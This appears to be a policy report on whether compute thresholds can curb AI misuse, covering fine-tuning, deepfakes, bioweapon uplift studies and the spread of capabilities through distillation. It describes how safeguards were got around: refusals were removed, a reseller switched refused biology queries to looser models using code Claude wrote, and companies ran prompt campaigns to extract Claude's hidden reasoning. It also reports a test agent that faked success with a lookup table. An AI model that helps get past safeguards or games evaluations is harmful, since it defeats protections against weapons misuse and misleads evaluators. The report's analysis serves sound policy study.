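The biology version was trained to answer specialist questions while searching the web. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on all the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models performed about equally well. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help toward creating known threats.

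The comparison with other open-weight models was closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed versions of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but on most tests at least one of these models scored about as well as gpt-oss did before fine-tuning. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public but would not advance them much.

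Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. Even after targeted training, the model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Training for hacking achieved even less. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from security competitions. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and remained below o3's. In simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. They found that gpt-oss failed mostly because of general problems, such as poor time management, tool errors and abandoning good approaches too early, which more hacking practice did little to fix.

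OpenAI used the results in its decision to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. The study used small training sets and simple agent software, and real attackers might do better with more specialized tools. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models, but this omission would tend to make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

The study's age is a bigger problem, because it compared models from mid-2025 and open-weight models have since become far stronger. GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through AISI's simulated network before it stalled, and GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox. Someone fine-tuning either of these for hacking would start with a model that handles tools and long tasks much better than gpt-oss could. The finding that the worst version of gpt-oss remained below o3 is therefore no reassurance about these newer models. Wallace and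 colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the "High" level.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning would now add more than it did in 2025. A model that has already been trained extensively in hacking may have little left to gain. But if general clumsiness held gpt-oss back, specialized practice could help a more competent model a great deal. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, which is weak evidence that such practice is worthwhile. However, Z.ai is a major developer, and a criminal group would find it hard to do the same.

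Fine-tuning on the scale that OpenAI assumed is also the only kind that a compute rule might cover. In early 2024, 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million, so $1 million bought at most 10^24. An attacker who spent more than about $3.3 million could have passed a third of 10^25 operations, the European fallback threshold for modifying someone else's model. A criminal wouldn't report the project to the European Commission, so enforcement would depend on whether the company renting out the chips noticed it.

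Ordinary misuse rarely requires fine-tuning. Extra training can make propaganda more persuasive and phishing emails tidier, but propagandists and phishers can manage without it. Biology is the most likely exception, because a specialized model may lack data that someone could add by fine-tuning it.

### Imitating a particular person

A general image model may have been trained on thousands of photographs of a film star but probably on none of a particular student or office worker. Fine-tuning on pictures of that person can enable the model to reproduce their likeness. This usually produces a small adapter that, together with a widely available model, can generate any number of new pictures of them.

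In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models of this kind, nearly all on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some makers said they had used as few as 20 pictures of a person, and one tutorial advertised 15-minute training on a consumer-grade computer.

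The researchers examined roughly 2,000 of the models more closely, and 96% of those targeted women. Most of the 100 most popular models depicted actresses, musicians or other well-known women, but one model on the site imitated an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images, so they inferred each model's purpose from its name, labels and description. About 15% of the models on Civitai carried the label "sexy", while very few carried an openly pornographic one. The site banned suggestive pictures of real people, which gave makers a reason to hide what a model was for. The number of models intended for sexual images is therefore uncertain, and some downloads surely had other purposes.

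Here too, a few people did the fine-tuning for many others. The Civitai models came from 2,804 accounts, and each account's models were downloaded about 5,300 times on average. One account had uploaded 975 models. Someone who wants fake pictures of a famous actress can download a finished model and only has to run it.

Someone who wants fake pictures of a classmate probably won't find a model already fine-tuned on that person, but many of these people don't need one. During the Grok episode, users made images of strangers undressed by submitting one photograph and a short request to an unmodified service. Fine-tuning is useful for someone who wants many consistent pictures of the same person in new scenes, especially when no image service will make them. Hawkins and colleagues could count only public models, so nobody knows how many people make private ones.

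Fine-tuning causes an additional harm when the training pictures show real sexual abuse of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to get such material removed from the internet, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The total included 3,443 videos, an increase of 26,385% on the previous year according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), which implies about 13 videos the year before.

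AI images made up only 1% of the abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded in 2025, but the charity found more of them in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that people often train the models on pictures of real victims, which victimizes those children again. The totals don't show which images came from fine-tuned models, so we can't tell from them how much of this abuse depends on fine-tuning.

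The IWF wants the European Union to ban the fine-tuned models as well as the images. EU lawmakers are debating a revision of the Child Sexual Abuse Directive, and in *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, the IWF proposes that the revision make it illegal to create, possess or distribute the models. Such a ban would apply however much compute the fine-tuning took.

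### Whether fine-tuning deserves its own class

A separate class for misuse that needs fine-tuning is of little use for judging training-compute controls, because these controls miss nearly all harmful fine-tuning, just as they miss inference. The multimillion-dollar project that OpenAI imagined is a rare exception. Combining the fine-tuning and inference classes would also avoid implying that such misuse is difficult. Needing fine-tuning is hardly an obstacle when people can download a model that has already been fine-tuned.

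The distinction between running a model and fine-tuning one is more useful for choosing other controls. Far fewer people alter and republish models than use them, and they usually republish them on public sites. A hosting company can remove a model made to imitate a private person, and a legislature can ban models trained on abuse images, without interfering with everyone who runs AI at home. Neither measure reliably destroys existing copies, but both can make new ones harder to find.

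Fine-tuning should therefore remain a separate category, limited to people who have to fine-tune a model themselves because they want a likeness that no existing model has been trained to reproduce, a skill that no available model has, or help from a new model that still refuses their requests. When someone downloads a model that another person has already altered, the harm belongs under inference.

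## Biological weapons

Using AI to make a biological weapon falls into several of this report's classes, because two different kinds of model could help. A general chatbot can explain published science, suggest why an experiment failed and answer follow-up questions. For this, a person only has to run a model, provided that a capable one will answer. A biological design model is trained on data about proteins, genes or other molecules, and predicts how they behave or proposes new ones. A person may be able to run an existing design model, but if none does what they want, they have to fine-tune one or train one from scratch, which takes far less compute than frontier training.

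The two kinds of model also help different people. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that chatbots might help novices do what once took training, while some design tools could advance the science itself and make deadlier attacks possible. Experts at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) drew much the same distinction. The distinction is starting to become less clear because language models working as agents can already choose and operate some of the specialized tools, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

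### Uplift from chatbots

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, reported that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Like most early studies, RAND's study tested planning and finding information and involved no laboratory work. Models have since improved so much that the result is mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic ran its own trial in 2025, in which novices worked on questions about acquiring a bioweapon. It found notable uplift from Claude, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group that small, one unusually able person can change the result.

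Models also do very well on written tests of expert skill. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to solve practical problems in virology laboratories. The leading model of early 2025 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices can use this knowledge. Their 57 participants, who had little or no experience with complex biological experiments, worked on hard questions and computer tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using several leading models and only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each worked under just one of these conditions.

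The novices were about four times as accurate with models as without them (the plausible range is 2.6 to 6.9 times). With models, they beat experts working without AI on three of the four test sets the experts had taken. The models alone often did better than the assisted novices, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have.

That is a very large effect, but every task took place on a computer. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and some, unlike ordinary novices, had tested language models before.

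The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial by the research organization Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The participants received only safety training. Each worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless virus.

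| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row shows no sign of uplift. The second suggests some, though the difference is just short of statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further before they got stuck. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

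After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial doesn't establish that the models helped, but it makes a huge effect on a typical task unlikely. It provides much weaker evidence about the whole sequence, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

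The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop these models, helped pay for the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### Why high test scores and small laboratory gains can both be true

In a written test, an expert gives the model a clear question and the relevant facts, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not know which facts matter, what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than the rest. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because it's easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

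A project also fails if any one of its steps fails. Suppose a project has four steps, and a novice working alone has a 50% chance of completing each of the first three and a 10% chance of completing the last, which depends on manual skill. If a model raises the first three chances to 90% and doesn't affect the last, the chance of finishing rises from 1.25% to about 7.3%. That is nearly six times as high, but about 93% of assisted novices still fail. In a trial with 77 people in each group, about one person would finish without the model and five or six with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

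The models of 2025 also gave bad advice. In the original analysis of the trial, manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle in one of the tasks, because 56 of the 60 assisted participants who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat logs. Many people had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. In their final attempts, 27 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method, although both choices could be worked out on a computer. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

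If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may have been more capable, but better advice might still have made a real difference. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find more uplift.

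### Biological design models

Researchers use biological design models to develop medicines and vaccines, but some of these models' abilities could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced tools and rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

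These models need much less training compute than large language models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, as Sastry and colleagues note. RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source tool for the same purpose, took at most 3.7 × 10^20, which cost about $10,000 in 2023 according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023). Training it took at most about two and a half times the compute needed to write the million phishing emails in the earlier calculation. A single H100 could do the training in about two weeks at the speed assumed there.

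| Model or threshold | Training operations |
|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | at most 3.7 × 10^20 |
| AlphaFold 2 | under 10^23 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, a large Chinese protein model | about 6 × 10^23 |
| Largest biological training runs on record | about 10^24 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 |
| California and New York threshold | 10^26 |

The figure for the largest runs comes from Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a database of 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. Epoch AI could estimate training compute for only a small share of them, so larger runs may exist, especially inside drug companies.

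A lower compute threshold for biology would catch more of these models, but not many. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that, of the biological models it compared, only xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the 10^23 threshold in President Biden's order, though more than a dozen others came within a factor of ten. An even lower threshold would mean regulating many university groups. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) raises this problem and also questions whether compute is a good guide to risk in biology at all.

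The largest biological models may eventually exceed the general thresholds. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that the compute used to train leading ones is growing two- to fourfold a year. At that rate, it would rise from 10^24 operations to 10^25 in roughly two to three years. Even then, the European rules might not apply to models that output only protein sequences. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law for Now* explains that the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

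Epoch AI thinks that the supply of good data limits what these models can do more than compute does. This may be especially true of the abilities most relevant to misuse.

People can download the weights of about 23% of the models in the database, so if one of these already has the ability someone wants, they only need to run it. Fine-tuning is also routine in this field. About one in five of the models is a fine-tuned version of another.

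Keeping a tool closed protects it less than it used to. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur et al., 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild selected functions of three tools for designing proteins or other molecules. Each agent got the training data, 12 hours on one data-center graphics card, and either the full paper about the tool or only its abstract. The best agents matched the originals of the two simpler tools on the chosen measure, at an average cost of about $13 and $19 per attempt. An agent using the open-weight model Kimi K3 matched the original of the simplest tool and reached 98% of the other simpler tool's score in its best attempt.

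None of the agents clearly reproduced the most complex tool. One appeared to succeed but had built a lookup table of known structures instead of a working model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused to take part.

The agents optimized for a single measure, so a copy with a matching score may not be as good overall. For two of the tools, the agents may also have drawn on published code in their training data. Still, training a small specialized model used to take an expert, and an agent can now do much of that work for the price of a meal. The remaining obstacle is data, which Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied.

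### Leaving dangerous data out

Only 3.2% of the models in Epoch AI's database have any documented safeguards, and among biological models other than large language models the figure is 1.4%. One of the few safeguards in use is to leave dangerous data out of training, on the theory that a model can't help much with what it hasn't learned. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, and of the open-weight version of ESM3, a protein model, left out certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens.

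Excluding data is a doubtful safeguard once the weights are public, because someone can fine-tune the model on the missing data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) finds that fine-tuning may restore the excluded abilities, although excluding data has sometimes held up better in language models. GovAI judges the misuse risk of Evo 2 to be low even after such fine-tuning, because other public models already outperform it. For the same reason, excluding data from one model does little if other developers don't do the same.

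When excluding data does work, a misuse that needed only inference now needs fine-tuning. The size of that obstacle depends on whether the person can get the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes restricting access to a narrow set of sensitive pathogen data and leaving the vast majority of biological data open. It argues that good biological data takes money and expertise to produce, while AI is becoming available to almost everyone. Such a restriction would work best for unpublished data, since people can keep copies of data that is already public.

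### The cases that Anthropic described

The September 2026 report from Anthropic also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support developing biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries and did not claim that anyone intended harm. All five projects could also have had legitimate uses, such as vaccines or painkillers.

One platform resold access to Claude to virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's filter blocked requests for help with a grant application for research on altering a mosquito-borne virus. The company banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. The platform then began using rival models with looser safeguards for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this switching because the operator had described the problem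 as excessive refusals.

In another case, a researcher planned bird flu experiments with Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of it took place on Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic thinks these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. A customer of a different reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application for research on a family of viruses. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

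The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. The filter mostly didn't interfere, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known mass-casualty weapons, and the people in these cases were trained scientists working on new compounds.

These people already had training, and at least some had laboratories and state support. The cases are therefore evidence that working scientists want AI models for sensitive research and will go to some trouble to get them, but not that a chatbot can enable a novice to make a bioweapon. Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

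Outsiders can't check much of this. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic keeps making claims nobody can verify and that journalists repeat them without question. The complaint is fair, though a single social media user is not much of an authority. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the reseller platform with government authorities and the other AI companies affected, but that doesn't help an ordinary reader check them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its strongest safeguards work and that its rivals' are weaker.

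Some of the details embarrass Anthropic, though, such as the banned operator's quick return and Claude's part in writing the code. A company inventing or polishing a story would probably have left those out. The events are therefore fairly credible, but the estimates of how much Claude helped are only the company's opinion.

### Whether a running model is enough

The claim that bioweapons uplift needs only inference depends on four premises: a capable enough model exists, people can use it without effective safeguards, lack of knowledge is what stops would-be attackers, and those attackers have the necessary materials and practical skill. If any of these is false for a particular person, running a model won't be enough for that person to get a weapon.

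**A capable model probably exists** for help with published science, but it's uncertain whether one exists for anything more. Anthropic says its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can't say the same of its current ones. Better tests may not settle the matter. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous ability is harder to observe and measure in biology than in hacking. Researchers can test a model on a simulated network and see within hours whether it breaks in, but they can't have people try to build a real weapon.

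**People can use the model without effective safeguards.** This was largely true of the 2025 models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards. It remains true of open-weight models, since altered copies refuse almost nothing. It is less true of the strongest closed models. The bird flu researcher had to use weak models, and Claude Fable 5 wouldn't even help rebuild tools that are already public.

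That protection lasts only until a comparable model appears without the safeguards. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can produce one. Anthropic reports that a model trained this way on Claude's answers doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards but can inherit dangerous abilities, even when the answers contain little about biology. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the dangers of distillation because it is in a dispute with several Chinese companies over the practice, but general reasoning skill probably does carry over to biology.

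Lack of knowledge is part of what stops novices. Many participants in the Active Site trial failed because they used the wrong materials, which is a failure of knowledge. But of the 29 who got both the materials and the method right, 17 still failed. Knowledge is a smaller obstacle for trained scientists, and a model may mostly save them time.

**The attacker has the materials and skill.** This is the most disputed premise. Skeptics say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio article by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), replies that the term covers very different skills. It argues that a novice can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, and that the simplest routes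 to harm need only the basic skills. It adds that many people already have these skills, since American colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022 alone.

The trial's results partly support both sides. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. Yet over 93% of them failed to complete the three central tasks, so learning individual techniques was evidently easier than completing a series of them. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and obtain materials, which the participants did not have to do, and companies that screen DNA orders might refuse the attacker's order.

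However, 39 four-hour sessions total 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined attacker could practice for much longer. The low completion rate is therefore good evidence that novices can't do this quickly, but weaker evidence that they can't do it at all.

Automation may eventually reduce the need for manual skill. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory in which AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, says such laboratories could lower the barriers to both useful and dangerous work. But people built this one, kept it supplied and dealt with some of the equipment failures. The demonstrations didn't involve cells or animals, and they don't show that a novice could use the laboratory to do anything dangerous.

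The premises hold best for a trained scientist with a laboratory, who probably needs a chatbot least. A novice may need no computation beyond inference, but computation isn't the main thing a novice lacks. The cases below are sorted by person and aim.

| Person and aim | Least demanding computation | Main remaining obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Novice who wants guidance on published science | Inference | Practical skill, materials, knowing what to ask |
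| Trained scientist who wants to work faster | Inference | Materials, experiments that fail for new reasons |
| Anyone who wants help that only the strongest closed models can give | Frontier training, or inference if the safeguards fail | Safeguards, and the wait for an equally good open-weight model |
| Skilled team that wants a new biological design | Inference with a public tool if one is good enough, otherwise fine-tuning or small-scale training | Suitable data, laboratory testing |

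## Capabilities that only new frontier training creates, and how fast they spread

Some attackers want help that no model within their reach can give, such as help breaking into a hardened network. Their misuse needs frontier training under the rule above. They could in principle do that training themselves, but nearly all of them wait for a developer to train a better model and for someone to publish, steal or copy it. How long they have to wait therefore matters more than how much computing power they own.

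### Wrongdoers who train their own models

None of the fraudsters, propagandists and intruders described so far trained a large model from scratch. The obvious reason is cost, since a criminal group with $100 million could put it to better use than a training run. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, the group can also get most of the capabilities it wants for free by waiting.

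States are more likely candidates because they have the money and a lead of a few months can matter in a war. But the state-linked users in Anthropic's September 2026 report used existing models. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data on a single person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Engineers working on a system for a Chinese city's police used a model to build a tool that compares people's movements with police records.

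Both thought they were using Chinese models, Kimi and DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the companies that make those models had been secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, so the material ended up with an American company. A government that learned of this would have good reason to want a model on its own servers, but it could download an open-weight model without training anything.

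Surveillance and weapons also use specialized models that recognize faces, license plates or vehicles. These models are usually far smaller than frontier language models, and a state can train them without coming near any threshold. A state would need frontier training mainly for a general ability it can't get elsewhere, such as breaking into hardened networks, which GPT-6 Astra did without its safeguards.

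Training thresholds would hardly restrain such a state. California can't regulate a foreign army, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Chip export controls could at least slow a foreign government down.

### Copying a closed model through its answers

Distillation, which trains a weaker "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers, is a cheaper way to approach the frontier. Developers often distill their own models. In January 2025, DeepSeek published small models trained on the answers of its large model R1. In Epoch AI's data, the version with about 33 billion weights scores 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scores 47%.

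Anthropic objects to companies doing this covertly with Claude. It reports disrupting campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February 2026 and gives counts for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
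| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax ran a reseller of American models through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts. Most of the companies got access to Claude through resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. The companies especially wanted Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step work it does before answering. Claude normally shows only a summary of this reasoning, so they looked for ways to make it write out the rest. One company tried more than 12,000 prompts, each using a different technique, and then ran a larger campaign with the few that worked.

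Training on the copied answers takes little compute. Suppose Alibaba kept 2,000 tokens from each of its 151 million exchanges and used them to train a model like Qwen 3.5, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token. That would take

6 × (1.7 × 10^10 weights) × (3 × 10^11 tokens) ≈ 3 × 10^22 operations,

or about 1/300 of the European threshold. If the exchanges were ten times as long, it would still take only about 1/30.

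But the student has to be a good model already. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, nearly 200 times as much as this imagined distillation. Distillation lets a company that can afford one large training run get closer to companies that can afford much larger ones, but it doesn't give a criminal with a few graphics cards a frontier model.

These companies sell general-purpose models, so copying Claude isn't the kind of misuse considered here, though it may be wrong for other reasons. It matters because several of the companies publish their models' weights, so a skill copied from a closed model can reach anyone. Z.ai is the clearest case. Before it released GLM-5.3, which later built working attacks on Firefox, its researchers turned public lists of software flaws into hacking puzzles and set out to collect other models' solutions. They first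 tried Anthropic's Fable, but its cyber safeguards degraded the results, so they switched to another American company's models, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

The evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and outsiders can't tell how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from copying and how much from Z.ai's own training. If Anthropic's account is right, a closed model's safeguards can slow the spread of a skill as well as stop individual users. The speed of that spread would also depend on the least protected frontier model, because a company can choose which model to copy.

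### Why capabilities spread while the frontier moves ahead

Even without copying, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware turns the money into operations at a rate f_h, and algorithms turn the operations into performance at a rate f_a, so performance is

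p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both rates improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders move further ahead.

According to the paper, the computing performance that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. Together, these rates would cut the cost of reaching that accuracy about 160-fold in four years. The actual cost fell by a similar amount, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, which is at least 200-fold.

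If language models improved at the same combined rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $8 million in two years and $600,000 in four. A developer that spent $100 million two years from now would get what costs about $1.3 billion today. Leading developers have also raised their spending faster than others, which further widens their lead.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest investors and later spread to everyone else. The record so far fits this fairly well. For instance, Mythos Preview could turn Firefox patches into attacks before GLM-5.3 could.

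The model describes who can afford to train, but most wrongdoers never train anything, so it needs one change before it applies to misuse. A fraudster who can't afford to train an AI system can still use one once training costs fall within the budget of a single developer willing to publish the weights. The wait therefore depends more on the least cautious developer with enough money than on the average one. Pilz and colleagues recognize that publication lets others skip the investment, and this exception to the model turns out to be the usual route.

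The value of a continuing lead at the frontier also depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that where performance has a ceiling, leaders gain little from further progress and others catch up. Fraud and persuasion already seem to be near such a ceiling, since extra training compute adds little to a model's persuasiveness. Where two sides compete directly, as in hacking, even a small lead can be valuable. The owners of the strongest models can use them to find and fix flaws before others can exploit those flaws with weaker models. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favor the attacker even when the defender has the better model.

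### Current lags

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date.

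The "not clearly better" standard is generous to open-weight models. Because the index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

Other details suggest that four months is too short. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. And the index leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. A newly discovered ability will probably take six months or more to reach downloadable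 models, although AISI's estimate for hacking, four to seven months, is only slightly longer than Epoch AI's average.

The same lag also now leaves a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a model four months behind the frontier now trails it by almost twice as many points. The acceleration came around the time developers turned to reasoning models.

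A person with one gaming card has to wait longer, because the best open-weight models don't fit on it. In 2025, Epoch AI compared models that run on a single RTX 5090 with the best models of any size on two exams, a combined intelligence index, and a popularity ranking. The small models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a Korean model from July 2025, scored 74% on the science exam, about the same as OpenAI's o1 had seven months earlier (75%).

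Exam scores may overstate the ability of small models, which are more likely to be optimized for particular benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, beat the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science test, a lag of about six months. But on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, it ranked below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which puts the lag at 18 months or more. The LMArena result is more relevant to fraud that requires a model to hold a natural conversation.

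Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That is a reasonable guess for abilities that exams measure well. It is less certain for long, self-directed tasks such as taking over a network, where small models do worse and a gaming card's memory is a tighter limit.

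### When a capability drops below a threshold

Falling training costs also mean that a developer can eventually reach a dangerous capability without crossing the legal line. Suppose that a capability now takes 10^26 operations and that better algorithms cut the requirement sixfold every year. The time until it takes only 10^25 is

log(10) ÷ log(6) ≈ 1.29 years,

or about 15 months. From then on, a developer could train a model with this capability while staying under both the American state thresholds and the European one.

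Sixfold is fast compared with other estimates. Epoch AI's 2025 review puts the yearly gain from better training techniques and data at about threefold, and the image-recognition figures above imply about 2.5-fold.

| Yearly efficiency gain | From 10^26 to 10^25 operations | From 10^26 to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 15 months | 31 months |
| Threefold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 2.5-fold | 30 months | 60 months |

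These rates may not apply at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If efficiency at 10^25 operations rose fourfold a year instead of sixfold, the compute needed would take 20 months to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, instead of 15. The added delay is probably modest over that range, and much larger for someone hoping to train a capable model on a few gaming graphics cards.

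Actual models have already gone through something like this. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training operations | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
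| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Three open-weight models are below the European threshold even though they are much more capable than GPT-4, which is above it. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about a tenth of the compute. That would be faster than the sixfold rate, but Epoch AI marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and part of Kimi's score may come from copied answers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI tested on hacking, took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% less than the European threshold, but the estimate is so rough that the model could easily be on either side.

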